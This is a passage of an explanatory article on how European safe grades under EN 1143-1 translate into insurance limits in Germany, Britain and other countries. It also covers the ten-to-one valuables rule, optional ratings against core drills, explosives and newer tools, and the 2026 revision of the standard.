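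The model also applies to the steady ratio of euros to RU. A Grade VII safe may hold five times as much as a Grade III safe, so if the insurer accepts the same expected loss at every grade, successful burglaries of Grade VII safes would have to be only a fifth as frequent. Loss statistics could confirm or refute this prediction.

It may well be wrong, because the three factors aren't independent. A safe known to hold more attracts more attacks, and from better-equipped gangs. If doubling the contents from €200,000 to €400,000 made attacks 50% more frequent, the expected loss in the example would triple, from €600 to €1,800, even with no change in the burglars' skill.

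An average also does not show how large the worst loss could be. A one-in-ten yearly chance of losing €100,000 and a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of losing €10 million both average €10,000 a year. A small insurer could easily pay the first claim but might not survive the second. This may be one reason VdS sends large business risks to the head office, which can see how much the company already has at stake elsewhere.

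### The evidence behind the limits

VdS attributes its limits to long experience shared with insurers and the police. Its 2014 guidelines for businesses cite similar origins, adding the makers and installers of security systems. VdS notes that every burglar works differently and that its classes and gradations belong to its own system and aren't absolute judgments.

Testing the limits would require knowing how many safes of each grade are in use, how many burglars attack them each year, how many attacks succeed and how much is lost. VdS does not print these figures with the limits, and a search found no published losses by safe grade. Insurers may hold the data privately.

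The published totals are too broad to help, because most of the claims they cover probably didn't involve a graded safe. DW's *Lockdown plus home-working equals bad 2020 for burglars* (2021) reports that the GDV, the German insurers' association, counted 85,000 break-in claims in 2020 and €230 million in payments. That is about €2,700 per claim, far below the limit for even the weakest safe.

Later figures have the same problem. Aktion-tu-was, a German crime-prevention campaign, puts burglary losses at €340.6 million in 2024, up from €269.4 million the year before. It also reports that 45.7% of home burglaries in 2024 never got beyond an attempt, and sees this as evidence that prevention works. Burglars mostly got in through windows and patio doors, so even if prevention works, the figure reflects the security of those entry points more than that of safes.

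Insurers' experience can still be useful without published data, but it is better at revealing limits that are too high than limits that are too low. An insurer that set its limits far too high would notice when the claims came in, and would lower them or charge more. If it set them too low, customers would buy heavier safes than they need, and the insurer might never find out because this doesn't produce claims.

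It also works better for low grades than for high ones. There are many small safes and, presumably, regular burglaries to learn from. Successful attacks on Grade XII strongrooms must be very rare, so a few decades without one wouldn't show whether the €7.5 million limit was sound or insurers had just been lucky.

The limits will also need to be reviewed if the test changes. DIN has already published a draft of the next edition of EN 1143-1, and any new tool weight or threshold could change what a grade means without changing the insured sum listed beside it.

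### Anchoring and old safes

Burglars who carry a light safe away can take as long as they like to open it, so a free-standing safe under 1,000 kg must be anchored for the VdS business and bank limits to apply.

The owner is responsible for anchoring the safe. VdS recommends that the maker or an approved service company do the work and record it on a standard form, so the owner can later prove that the safe was properly anchored.

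VdS gives households two different weight thresholds for anchoring a safe. Its 2024 guide generally recommends anchoring any safe under 1,000 kg, while its consumer page requires a household safe either to weigh at least 200 kg or to be anchored. An unanchored 300 kg safe meets the requirement but goes against the recommendation, so its owner should ask the insurer which applies. Polizei Bremen advises anchoring the safe regardless, keeping it out of sight, and noting the details on its plate to help the police trace it if someone steals it whole.

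Old safes in a business are given the limit for the lower of two neighbouring grades, which is €200,000 for the D 10 armoured safe. For banks, VdS lists old models beside the modern grades and lets the insurer decide whether to cover them and for how much.

That list puts the D 1 safe in the same row as the D 10, next to Grade III. The D 10 had to withstand an attack test, while the D 1 only had to meet construction rules, so an insurer has good reason to treat the D 1 more cautiously.

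The old A and B steel cabinets have much lower limits. In a household, the limit is €1,000 for an A cabinet, no more than for an ordinary locked cupboard, and €10,000 for a B cabinet. These limits apply only to cabinets built before the end of 2003, when the industry withdrew the construction rules and stopped checking makers. A newer cabinet may carry the same letter without anyone having checked how it was made.

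### Losses above the limit

The German word for the insured limit, *Entschädigungsgrenze*, means "compensation limit". If a business keeps €300,000 in a safe with a limit of €200,000 and burglars take everything, the business bears at least €100,000 of the loss itself. The policy determines whether exceeding the limit has any further consequences.

A loss below the limit isn't always fully covered either. In household insurance, the customer and insurer must agree how much of the limit can apply to valuables such as cash, jewellery, furs and art. A safe with a limit of €200,000 may therefore be insured for much less in banknotes. VdS also warns that a poor repair or conversion can endanger the cover and leave the owner to bear part of the loss.

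A burglary in Gelsenkirchen shows how far a compensation cap can fall short of the loss, although the bank's rental contracts set this cap, not an insurance policy. After Christmas 2025, burglars entered a savings bank through an underground car park and broke into the vault with a huge drill. According to stol.it, they opened nearly all of the bank's roughly 3,100 safe-deposit boxes by force. VdS treats such boxes as simple containers with no security rating of their own, so their protection depends on the vault around them.

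The contracts limit compensation to €10,300 per box. Customers who say they lost more are suing the bank, some for as much as €390,000, n-tv's *Prozesse um Sparkassen-Einbruch mit Millionenbeute vorerst ausgesetzt* (2026) reports. In July 2026 the court suspended the first cases because it wanted an expert report on how the bank had protected the boxes. Investigators now put the possible loss at about €150 million, according to dpa-AFX's *Sparkassen-Einbrecher machten etwa 150 Millionen Euro Beute* (2026). If the courts uphold the limit, the bank will owe its customers at most about €32 million.

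## British cash ratings and the ten-to-one rule for valuables

British insurers usually express a safe's insured limit as a cash rating, the most cash they will normally cover in it overnight. The limit for jewellery, watches and other valuables is usually ten times the cash rating. The full scale below comes from *What are the different grades of a safe?*, a customer guide by the insurance broker Howden.

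| Grade | Cash (£ thousand) | Valuables (£ thousand) |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | 2 | 20 |
| S2 | 4 | 40 |
| 0 | 6 | 60 |
| I | 10 | 100 |
| II | 17.5 | 175 |
| III | 35 | 350 |
| IV | 60 | 600 |
| V | 100 | 1,000 |
| VI | 150 | 1,500 |
| VII | 250 | 2,500 |

S1 and S2 are the two classes of security cabinet, which have their own standard, EN 14450. The insurer NFU Mutual gives the same two figures for Grade 0 in *Is your home safe providing enough protection for your valuables?*, and Which? Trusted Traders gives the same cash ratings up to Grade VI in *Should you choose a digital or key-operated safe?*. The Grade VII figures come only from Howden.

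The ratings apply to cash left overnight. This suits the test, which measures how well a closed safe resists burglars. During the day, a robber can threaten the staff until they open the safe.

Unlike the German table, the British scale has no separate column for safes with an alarm, but Howden says an insurer may raise the limit if the safe is linked to the alarm or has an anti-duress device. Howden also says the valuables rating varies between insurers.

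The scale has probably stayed the same for almost 20 years. The Crime Prevention Website's *Why you might want a safe*, written by a former police officer around 2013, lists the same figures up to Grade VI. The Malaysian edition of CEN's 2012 standard has an annex that reprints the British cash ratings in euros, apparently in thousands (9 for Grade 0, 51 for Grade III and 146 for Grade V). Every figure fits a rate of €1.46 to the pound, which the pound last reached in 2007. Consumer prices have risen by well over half since then, so insurers now cover much less cash in a Grade III safe in real terms, though nobody seems to have decided to reduce the cover.

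### What AiS approval means

British sellers often advertise a safe as "AiS approved", meaning approved by the Association of Insurance Surveyors, whose members inspect premises for insurers. The association's *Certificate of Approval* (2023) for Burton Safes states that the association has done no testing and that its approval is not a product certification. The approval relies on other bodies' test certificates being correct, and it ends when the test certificate does. The Burton certificate covers one model, an S2 cabinet, which the British certifier Sold Secure had certified until 31 May 2024, so the approval had less than a year to run.

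Some sellers claim more than this. Simply Safes tells customers that independent surveyors have tested AiS-approved safes, which contradicts the association's own wording.

AiS decides which test certificates to accept. *How safe is a safe?*, a set of slides from about 2011 by Mike Palmer Consultancy, whose consultant had worked with safes for 40 years, explains why it began doing so. British insurers had at first assumed that all safes certified to EN 1143-1 met the same standard. Then a laboratory called SSF attacked two certified safes, sold as Grade III and Grade V, and concluded that they deserved at most Grade I and Grade II respectively. On the British scale, that would cut the first safe's cash rating from £35,000 to £10,000 and the second's from £100,000 to £17,500. SSF hadn't been able to study the designs or plan its attacks, and expected a full test to produce lower results.

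The body that certified the two safes was accredited but didn't belong to the European Fire and Security Group, whose members check each other's work. Two safes are a very small sample, and those who requested the test included ESSA and another makers' association, Eurosafe, which had a commercial interest in the result. Even so, ordinary differences between laboratories don't easily explain a drop of three grades.

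The insurer Aviva told its surveyors to downgrade safes tested outside the group by two grades, or by one grade if the safe was below Grade II. The two-grade cut would still have left the Grade V safe rated at £35,000, twice what SSF's result justified. AiS suggested cutting the grade by one or two, or giving no rating at all.

AiS then set up its approval scheme. Companies send in copies of their test certificates, and AiS accepts those from the British certifier LPCB, from laboratories affiliated with the European group and from ECB-S. It also accepts Sold Secure's certificates for security cabinets. In response to the scheme, Burton set out to replace all its unapproved models, and an importer of safes tested in the Czech Republic sent a new range to VdS.

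AiS also publishes recommended cash ratings for a list of safes, many of which were made before European certification began. Certified Safes Ireland, a dealer, criticises the list in its *Frequently asked questions* because it includes safes that AiS admits nobody has tested or assessed. The dealer sells certified safes and so benefits from this argument, but the distinction matters to a buyer because an approval rests on a current test certificate, while a rating on the list may rest only on a surveyor's judgement.

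Shops also quote cash ratings for safes that have no certificate. The eSafes page *Eurograde 3 £35,000 Cash Rated* lists underfloor safes with a "recommended" rating of £35,000 alongside certified Grade III models. European testers can grade underfloor safes, but Certified Safes Ireland says none has an accredited certificate, because most of the protection comes from concrete that the installer pours. Safe Options, another seller, warns that if insurers have asked for a certificate, they are unlikely to cover the contents of a safe with only an "advisory" rating.

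### What the customer has to do

An insurer's duty to pay comes from the policy, not the safe's cash rating, and the policy sets conditions. AXA's *Council Combined Policy* (2018), written for local councils, requires the customer to keep insured property in full working order, fix defects as soon as possible and make any improvements AXA asks for. If the customer doesn't, AXA won't pay the claim. A council that knowingly left a faulty safe lock unrepaired could therefore get nothing, whatever the safe's grade.

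The customer must also describe the risk fairly before the policy starts. If a council makes an innocent mistake and AXA would have charged more had it known, AXA can pay only the same fraction of a claim as the council paid of the correct premium. Suppose the council paid £800 but should have paid £1,000 because its alarm covered less of the building than it had told AXA. After a theft of £30,000, AXA could pay £30,000 × 800 ÷ 1,000 = £24,000. If AXA would have refused to insure the council, it can cancel the policy from the start and return the premium.

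Each section of the policy adds its own conditions. The money section normally includes rules about who holds the keys and how much cash may stay in the safe outside business hours, and these rules differ between insurers. Safe Options lists the usual duties as installing the safe according to the maker's instructions, keeping it locked, and using the burglar alarm if the customer has told the insurer about one. According to Howden, an insurer may cover some items only while they are in the safe.

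Safes need to be anchored everywhere, but the required proof varies by country. Austria's association of security companies, VSÖ, makes anchoring part of the insurance for safes under 1,000 kg and requires a declaration of conformity as proof. Ireland's police, the Garda Síochána, warn in *Secure Safes & Standards* that a certificate is invalid if the safe isn't correctly anchored.

Proof of a safe's rating can also be lost when the safe is stolen. In a Dutch case, thieves took an old safe with valuable jewellery inside. The owner had no papers for the safe, and nobody could establish how it should be rated. The insurer paid something, but the owner argued that the policy entitled them to more. Kifid, the financial complaints body, wanted more evidence about the safe and postponed its decision in an interim ruling, *Tussenuitspraak Geschillencommissie Financiële Dienstverlening* (2011). A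 photograph of the plate inside the door, kept somewhere else, would help an owner in this position.

### Why jewellery gets ten times as much

Howden and NFU Mutual use the ten-to-one rule without explaining it, and no insurer seems to have published a reason for it. The Crime Prevention Website calls it a rule of thumb.

*Cash and Fire Ratings on Safes*, from the Irish retailer Allsafes, explains the ten-to-one rule by saying that valuables are "more difficult to steal" than cash. *Understanding the cash rating on your safe*, from the Australian retailer Safeguard Safes, gives the same reason. Taken literally, this is wrong, because a burglar who has opened the safe can pocket a £35,000 watch more easily than 1,750 twenty-pound notes.

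The usual and more plausible explanation is that cash keeps its full value when stolen, while a stolen necklace is worth far less to the thief, who has to find a buyer willing to take the risk. If thieves get a tenth of the insured value, £350,000 of jewellery is about as tempting as £35,000 in cash, and the same safe should be enough for both.

One problem with this inference is that the multiple varies between countries. It is ten in Britain, five in Ireland and two in the Netherlands, so by this logic thieves would receive 10%, 20% and 50% of the insured value. Stolen jewellery is easy to carry across a border, so a Dutch thief is unlikely to get five times as much for a ring as a British one.

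The multiple is also the same for all kinds of valuables. A thief can sell plain gold coins for close to their full price, but may get little for a well-known painting or an engraved watch. If resale value determined the limit, gold coins would have nearly the same limit as cash. Safe Options does advise customers to ask whether their insurer has special rules for particular kinds of valuables.

The more serious difficulty is that the insurer pays for what the owner has lost, regardless of what the thief receives. Suppose burglars empty a certain kind of safe once every 100 years on average. If it holds £35,000 in cash, the insurer's expected loss is £350 a year. If it holds £350,000 of jewellery that tempts burglars equally, the expected loss is £3,500 a year. The loss would fall to £350 only if burglars emptied the safe a tenth as often, and resale value alone gives no reason to expect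 that.

An insurer can accept the higher loss if it charges a higher premium. Premiums for jewellery normally rise with the insured value, so the customer with £350,000 of jewellery pays more. That premium covers the larger claim, and the jewellery's resale value helps to explain why a stronger safe isn't needed.

Other differences between cash and jewellery may matter. An owner can use photographs and valuations to prove what jewellery was in the safe, but cash leaves little evidence, so a false claim for cash is easier to make. The police can sometimes identify and return a stolen watch. Jewellery is also more often kept at home, and The Crime Prevention Website reports that police hear of very few break-ins to cash-rated safes, mainly because household burglars want to get out quickly. These differences would all justify a higher limit for jewellery, but none explains why the ratio is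 ten to one. That ratio may have lasted simply because it is easy to remember.

### One safe with both cash and jewellery

Suppose a Grade III safe holds £20,000 in cash and £150,000 of jewellery, each well below its own limit. Howden doesn't explain whether an owner can use both limits in full at the same time, so the answer depends on the insurer.

If the limits are separate, the owner could add £15,000 in cash and £200,000 of jewellery, and the full safe would hold £385,000. If jewellery is worth a tenth of its insured value to a thief, the contents would be worth £70,000 to the thief, more than the cash rating of a Grade IV safe.

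If the limits are meant to cap the thief's reward, the owner has to combine them:

cash + (valuables ÷ 10) ≤ cash rating

In this example, the total is £20,000 + £15,000 = £35,000, so the safe has already reached its limit. To add £5,000 in cash, the owner would have to remove £50,000 of jewellery. An owner who hasn't asked the insurer would be safer using the combined limit.

### The same grade in other countries

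Certifiers across Europe award Grade III for the same minimum score, but the insured limits that go with it vary widely.

| Country and use | Grade III, no alarm or alarm not specified | Grade III, alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, cash | £35,000 | Insurer may raise it |
| Britain, valuables | £350,000 | Insurer may raise it |
| Ireland, cash | €12,500 | €50,000 |
| Ireland, jewellery | €62,500 | €250,000 |
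| Netherlands, cash | €45,000 | Insurer may raise it |
| Netherlands, valuables | €90,000 | Insurer may raise it |
| Belgium, contents | €75,000 | – |
| France, insurable value | €55,000 | – |
| Austria, business | €100,000 | €200,000 |
| Austria, household | €200,000 | €400,000 |

The sources differ in authority. The Irish Safes Ratings Group, a voluntary body set up in 2016 at ESSA's request, sets the Irish figures, which An Garda Síochána published in January 2018. The Dutch figures come from *Information flyer safes*, a leaflet by the trade association VGW, and the Belgian ones from *Voorschriften voor de certificering van de inbraakweerstandsklasse van installaties voor waardeberging* (2005), by the insurers' association Assuralia. The French figure comes only from a seller, Armoire Plus, in *Coffres-forts homologués* (2023). The French maker Fichet Bauche quotes up to €110,000 for Grade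 IV in *A2P-certified safes*.

VSÖ issued the Austrian table in 2014. *Sicherheitsklassen & versicherbare Summen*, by the safe maker Wertheim, still uses the table's figures for Grades I to VI and applies them to Germany as well. At Grade 0, however, the Austrian household limit is half the German one.

Part of the gap arises because the usual British figure covers only cash, while the Austrian household limit covers cash and jewellery together. At €1.15 to the pound, the British limit for valuables is about €400,000 in a Grade III safe and about €200,000 in a Grade II safe, the same as the Austrian household limits with an alarm. Such a close match is probably luck, because at the 2007 exchange rate the British figures would have been about a quarter higher. But the comparison still suggests that British and Austrian insurers disagree less about a household's jewellery than the headline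 figures imply.

They also make different assumptions about the building. VGW assumes that the safe stands in an empty, unguarded and unsecured building in an urban area, and lets insurers raise the limit if the owner adds more security. In Ireland, a monitored alarm makes a much bigger difference. Without one, every safe from Grade II to Grade VI has the same €12,500 cash limit. With one, the limit doubles at Grade II, quadruples at Grade III and is 16 times as high at Grade VI.

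In the simple model of expected loss, an alarm is worth more on a stronger safe. The Irish approach fits this model better than Germany's flat factor of two, but the Irish group may go too far in the other direction, since some burglars give up on a strong safe even without an alarm.

Countries also differ in how steeply their limits rise with safe grade. Between Grade I and Grade VII, the minimum score for complete access rises 12-fold, from 50 to 600 RU. The Belgian limit also rises 12-fold, from €25,000 to €298,000, so Assuralia in effect sets the limit in proportion to resistance. The British cash rating and the Austrian business limit with an alarm both rise 25-fold, and the Austrian sums are three and a half times the British ones at both grades.

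Assuralia ties its sums to the November 2001 level of a Belgian building-cost index, so an insurer can update them for inflation. Its members may apply other rules. The British scale is not linked to prices in this way.

Allianz Switzerland's *Safe insurance* describes a simpler rule for households. The insurer covers jewellery and watches up to CHF 20,000 without a certified safe, or up to CHF 50,000 for a higher premium. That limit does not apply if the safe is rated Grade I or higher, weighs at least 100 kg or is built into a wall, so an ungraded safe can qualify by weight alone.

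These differences can matter more to an owner than several grades of resistance. An owner with €20,000 in cash and €150,000 of jewellery needs only a Grade II safe in an Austrian home with an alarm, because its limit there is €200,000. In Ireland, the same contents exactly reach the limit of a Grade III safe with a monitored alarm if the owner divides the jewellery's value by five and adds the cash. In the Netherlands, dividing the jewellery's value by two gives a total of €95,000, which calls for Grade V unless the insurer gives credit for other security. Grade V requires 270 RU for complete access and Grade II only 80, so the Dutch owner needs more than three times as much tested resistance as the Austrian owner.

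*Cash rating €90,000*, from the safe seller Allsafes, tells Irish customers that the limit for valuables is ten times the cash rating, which would allow €900,000 of jewellery in a Grade IV safe. The Irish group recommends a limit of €450,000, and only with a monitored alarm. In Australia, according to Safeguard Safes, insurers once published their assessors' views on how much a safe should hold but stopped when threatened with lawsuits. Makers there now set their own ratings by comparing their safes with others on the market.

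An insurer can use a grade from another country because the test is the same, but a foreign cash limit is based on assumptions about burglars, alarms and the goods inside. The Malaysian annex to CEN's standard converts the euro values of the British cash ratings at four ringgit to the euro, which gives Grade III a rating of 204,000 ringgit. The annex tells owners to agree the value with their insurer, but doesn't show whether anyone compared the sums with burglary losses in Malaysia.

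## Ratings added after core drills, explosives and stronger power tools

A safe can stay in use for decades with the same grade on its plate while burglars' tools improve. CEN has mostly responded to new kinds of attack by adding optional marks next to the grade rather than changing the grades. As a result, two Grade V safes have passed the same basic test, but testers may have used explosives or large core drills on only one of them.

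| Mark | What the testers use | Where it is available | Minimum score (RU) | Effect on German limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CD | Core drills | Safes from Grade IV, strongrooms from Grade VIII | 1,000 for safes, 10,000 for strongrooms | About one grade |
| EX | Solid explosives, then tools | Safes and strongrooms from Grade II | 4 to 225 after the blast | None |
| GAS | Explosive gas, then tools | Cash-machine safes from Grade II | 4 to 41 after the blast | None |
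| T2 | Newer and stronger tools | Every grade | Same as the ordinary test | None |

The minimum scores come from VdS's 2021 test rules, which follow the European standard, and the last column comes from the tables in VdS's 2024 guide. Cash-machine safes can't earn the CD mark.

### Core drills

Builders use core drills, which have hollow diamond-tipped bits, to make holes for pipes through reinforced concrete. In the ordinary strongroom test, a large core drill counts for 35 RU a minute, and the machine and one bit add 315 RU. A Grade VIII strongroom needs 825 RU, so it has to withstand (825 − 315) ÷ 35 ≈ 15 minutes of drilling. The CD mark raises the minimum against core drills to 10,000 RU, so the strongroom has to withstand (10,000 − 315) ÷ 35 ≈ 277 minutes, or about 4.6 hours.

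For safes, the CD minimum of 1,000 RU equals about 20 minutes with the same drill. That minimum is for a hand-sized opening, whereas the strongroom's is for complete access. With a smaller core drill, which has a coefficient of 15 and basic values of 63, reaching the same scores would take about an hour for the safe and 11 hours for the strongroom.

Even 4.6 hours of drilling is a small part of a weekend, so a strongroom with the CD mark still needs an alarm.

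An optional mark let CEN ask for much more drill resistance without downgrading strongrooms already in use. If CEN had lowered the drill's coefficient instead, it would have had to cut it from 35 to about 1.8 for the ordinary Grade VIII threshold to require 277 minutes of resistance. A Grade XIII strongroom that just reached 4,500 RU after two hours of drilling would then score only about 536 RU, which is Grade VI.

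The original coefficient of 35 mainly reflects the risk that someone will notice the attack, and that risk can be small in a closed bank. The burglars who drilled into the Gelsenkirchen savings bank, for example, had time to force open nearly all of its safe-deposit boxes.

Safes from Grade IV to Grade X all need at least 1,000 RU for the mark. That is more than eight times the ordinary partial-access score at Grade IV, but only about a tenth more than the ordinary score at Grade X. VdS counts the mark as one extra grade in every case. For a business with an alarm, this raises the insured limit from €300,000 to €500,000 at Grade IV and from €750,000 to €1 million at Grade VI.

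A Grade IV safe with the CD mark and a plain Grade V safe have the same insured cash limit but different weaknesses. The power tool from the earlier example takes at least 15 minutes to open the Grade IV safe fully and at least 24 minutes to open the Grade V safe fully. The plain Grade V safe, though, has no tested resistance to the largest core drills. Giving both safes the same limit is convenient for an insurer who doesn't know which tool a burglar will use.

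For bank strongrooms, how much the CD mark raises the limit depends on who issued the certificate. A Grade X strongroom with VdS approval has a limit of €4 million, or €5 million with the CD mark. If it is certified only to the European standard, the limit is €4 million with or without the mark. Only Grade XIII strongrooms with both VdS approval and the CD mark have a recommended limit above €10 million, and VdS lists no European equivalent.

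VdS doesn't explain the difference, and it has a commercial interest in its own approvals. But there is also a technical reason for caution, because the 2005 edition of the European standard had a weaker core-drill test than the current one. VdS warns that strongrooms and doors certified under that edition may still be in use. VdS had its own, stricter test, which it marked KB. In January 2010, a new German edition of the standard adopted VdS's method, and VdS renamed its mark CD to match. According to VdS, its own approvals always required the higher level, so a product with an old KB plate meets today's requirement.

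An old CD mark from another certifier may not mean that the strongroom passed the stronger test. The owner would have to find the original certificate and check which edition of the standard the laboratory used. If the certificate is missing, it is safer to assume the strongroom passed only the weaker test.

### What EX and GAS cover

The EX mark is for solid explosives. CEN added the GAS mark in 2012 for cash-machine safes of grades II to VIII, according to DIN's summary of that edition. Neither mark covers the other threat, so a cash machine marked only EX hasn't been shown to withstand gas. Some older machines are marked "Gas" or "Gas-EX", which VdS says refer to earlier requirements.

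In both tests, the testers set off a charge and then attack what is left of the safe with tools. Only the tool work after the blast counts towards the score.

In 2012, CEN also changed the solid explosives test for safes so that testers need only partial access after the blast, instead of complete access. A hand-sized hole is enough to take out banknotes, so a burglar could have emptied a safe that passed the old test. DIN doesn't give the old minimum scores, so it isn't clear how much stricter the test became overall. VdS's rules still require complete access for strongrooms and their doors.

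CEN changed the tests again in the 2019 edition. It now measures the explosive charge by its active content instead of its total weight, has lifted a restriction on how testers may use the charge, and has introduced a new formula for the amount of gas used at grades V to VIII. Safes marked EX in 2008, 2015 and 2022 may therefore have passed three different tests.

The GAS mark also depends on how much of the space inside the machine is filled. Up to Grade IV, the test assumes that the cash-handling mechanism takes up much of that space, which limits the amount of gas. VdS requires makers to explain this to users, and suggests that the machine's builder can add parts to fill unused space. A bank that later fits a smaller mechanism could make the mark unreliable without altering the safe.

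### Why so little resistance is required after the blast

After the blast, a Grade III safe needs to score only 6 RU. The table compares this minimum with the ordinary score for complete access and converts it to minutes of work with the simplest hand tools on the list, which count for 5 RU a minute and have a basic value of 0. The minimum after the blast applies to partial access for safes and to complete access for strongrooms, the only units that can reach Grade XIII.

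| Grade | Complete access, ordinary test (RU) | Minimum after the blast (RU) | Time with simple hand tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| II | 80 | 4 | 48 s |
| III | 120 | 6 | 1 min 12 s |
| IV | 180 | 9 | 1 min 48 s |
| V | 270 | 14 | 2 min 48 s |
| VI | 400 | 20 | 4 min |
| VII | 600 | 30 | 6 min |
| VIII | 825 | 41 | 8 min 12 s |
| X | 1,350 | 68 | 13 min 36 s |
| XIII | 4,500 | 225 | 45 min |

With other tools, the times at the lower grades are even shorter. A crowbar has a basic value of 5 RU, so using one brings the score to the Grade III minimum after 12 seconds. A typical power tool's basic value alone exceeds the minimum. In practice, a Grade III safe passes if the blast doesn't leave a hole that someone could reach through almost at once, so the score mainly shows whether the explosion alone opened the safe.

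Neither CEN nor VdS explains why the scores are so low. Each is 5% of the grade's ordinary score for complete access, rounded to a whole number. The percentage for safes may date from before 2012, when testers needed complete access rather than the partial access they need now.

The level is most likely low because an explosion wakes the neighbours, which leaves the burglars little time. Explosives are also hard to get and dangerous to handle. The ordinary scoring system would count all this in the tool's coefficient and basic value, but the EX and GAS scores leave the explosive out. In effect, CEN counts the explosion as the other 95% of the grade's score, which is 114 RU at Grade III and 4,275 RU at Grade XIII.

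That credit is reasonable if the noise makes burglars give up or brings the police quickly, but too generous if a gang can take the money and drive away within a few minutes. Even the highest grade of cash-machine safe, Grade VIII, only has to resist simple hand tools for about eight minutes after the blast, so if the police needed ten minutes to arrive, a gang could have it open before they got there.

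After the pull test on its anchoring, a Grade III cash-machine safe must resist another 22 RU of tool work, nearly four times as much as after an explosion. Pulling at a safe makes less noise than blowing it up, so the difference fits the idea that CEN requires less further resistance after a noisier attack.

### Protecting cash machines in other ways

An explosion damages the machine and the building even if the thieves get nothing. The simple model of expected loss therefore needs another term for cash machines:

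expected yearly loss = attack frequency × (damage + chance of success × cash held)

The table applies this to one machine. All the numbers are invented.

| Protection | Attacks per year | Damage per attack (€) | Chance of success | Cash held (€) | Expected yearly loss (€) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safe | 0.02 | 100,000 | 50% | 80,000 | 2,800 |
| Safe that resists explosions | 0.02 | 100,000 | 10% | 80,000 | 2,160 |
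| Half the cash, same number of attacks | 0.02 | 100,000 | 50% | 40,000 | 2,400 |
| Half the cash, half as many attacks | 0.01 | 100,000 | 50% | 40,000 | 1,200 |
| Ink staining, half as many attacks | 0.01 | 100,000 | 50% | 80,000 | 1,400 |

The stronger safe prevents four out of five thefts that would otherwise succeed, but it reduces the total loss by less than a quarter because the damage stays the same. If gangs responded with larger charges and the damage rose to €130,000, the expected loss would be €2,760, and almost all of the benefit would be gone.

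Keeping less cash in the machine helps a little by itself and much more if it makes the machine a less attractive target. Ink staining can also deter thieves, because a device stains the notes when someone forces the machine, making them hard to spend. The bank may still lose the notes in any one attack, but it benefits if gangs stop attacking its machines.

Both measures depend on gangs knowing about them and reacting. A gang may also move to another bank's machines, so a measure that works for one bank might do much less for a whole country. To find out, an insurer would need to know how many attacks failed, which protection each machine had, and whether attacks nearby increased. A fall in attacks alone wouldn't show that stronger safes had worked, since a bank may have fitted ink devices or removed machines in the same year.

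VdS's separate guideline for cash machines, VdS 5052, covers risk assessment and protective measures. Its general guide gives no higher limit for a safe with the EX or GAS mark. Under the model, a safe that cuts an explosive attack's chance of success from 50% to 10% could hold five times as much cash for the same expected loss of cash from explosions. One reason not to raise the limit is that the mark gives no extra protection against ordinary tools, which thieves can still use. Another is that more cash would attract more attacks, each of which would damage the building.

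### Stronger power tools

In 2019 CEN added T2, an optional test with newer and more powerful tools. CEN left the ordinary tool list almost unchanged, adding only a power supply, a plug and a cable connector. A safe without the T2 mark therefore keeps its grade, and a maker can still get a certificate for a new model without taking the test. VdS included T2 in its rules from May 2021.

To earn the T2 mark, a safe must reach the same minimum scores as in the ordinary test. To also earn the EX or CD mark, it must meet those minimums under the T2 rules. The tools have their own coefficients and basic values, so a stronger tool doesn't automatically lower the score.

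Electric hammers are an example. The most powerful one on the ordinary list uses up to 1,350 W, counts for 10 RU a minute and has a basic value of 25. T2 adds a hammer of up to 2,300 W, at 15 RU a minute and with a basic value of 37. If a Grade III safe only just passes against the older hammer, it holds out for (120 − 25) ÷ 10 = 9.5 minutes. To bring the score below 120 RU, the new hammer has to finish the job in less than (120 − 37) ÷ 15 = 5.5 minutes. It must therefore be more than 40% faster before the safe loses its grade. (The example leaves out the small basic values for chisels.)

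Other new tools don't have this disadvantage. One of the smaller grinders in T2 counts for 10 RU a minute, the same as the larger grinder on the ordinary list, but its basic value is 18 instead of 25. If both take the same time, the smaller grinder gives a score 7 RU lower. A safe that scored 125 RU in the ordinary test would drop to 118 RU and fail T2 at Grade III.

Buyers can infer little about a safe from a missing T2 mark. The maker may never have asked for the test, the safe may have failed it, or the model may be older than the test. Buyers also have little reason to insist on T2, because VdS's tables give no higher limit for it. A maker that pays for a second round of attacks and adds steel to pass them can't offer customers better cover unless an individual insurer agrees to it.

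T2 seems to have been added late. It isn't in the contents list of CEN's public draft of February 2017, but it is in the edition CEN approved in March 2019. It may have been a compromise between members who wanted a harder test and makers who wanted to keep their existing grades, though this is a guess.

### The 2026 draft

CEN started the current revision on 17 March 2026. The British version of its draft came out on 6 August, a week after the German one, and the public enquiry on the draft ran until 29 October.

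The main question is whether T2 will become compulsory, which can't be determined from the published summaries. The one change in coverage they show is that CEN's draft includes safe plinths, the bases on which safes stand, while the 2019 edition mentioned bases only for cash machines. This could matter for anchoring, because a safe bolted firmly to a weak base is still easy to take away.

Even the full draft may not settle the question of T2, since the test appeared only after the last public draft. That revision took 26 months from draft to publication. At the same pace, the next edition would come out around October 2028, more than nine years after the current one. Previous editions were seven or eight years apart, which is a long time if, as ESSA says, the tool weights need checking every few years.

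If CEN makes T2 compulsory, a new Grade III safe will have passed a harder test than an old one with the same grade, and insurers would have to decide whether to give both the same limit. If T2 stays optional, grades from different years will be easier to compare, but buyers will learn less from the ordinary test about how well a safe resists the tools burglars can get.

Germany once avoided this problem by changing the names, for example from D 1 to D 10 when attack tests replaced the construction rules for armoured safes, so an insurer could tell from the name which rules a safe had met. An EN 1143-1 grade alone doesn't show which edition of the standard was used. The year of manufacture on the plate is only a rough guide, because the maker may have built the safe under a certificate based on an earlier edition. VdS's own 2012 rules, for example, stayed in force until May 2021.

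### When a safe outlasts its test

CEN withdrew the first edition of EN 1143-1 on 31 August 2005. Withdrawing a standard affects later certificates but not safes that customers already own, so safes tested under the first edition may still be in use.

Small yearly improvements in tools can lower a safe's resistance by a whole grade over its lifetime. Suppose a new safe scored 150 RU, based on 12 minutes of work with a power tool at 10 RU a minute, plus basic values of 30. If better tools and techniques cut the time by 2% a year, and CEN kept the same scoring values, the safe would fall below the 120 RU needed for Grade III after about 14 years. After 30 years, the work would take six and a half minutes and the score would be 96 RU, which is Grade II. The 2% rate is hypothetical, and real progress probably comes in jumps, when a new kind of tool becomes cheap.

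The safe would still carry a Grade III plate. Factory checks make sure new safes match the tested sample, but they don't show how an installed safe would perform against new tools. VdS reports that under the older German rules, even these checks ended after a transition period once new test rules had replaced the old ones.

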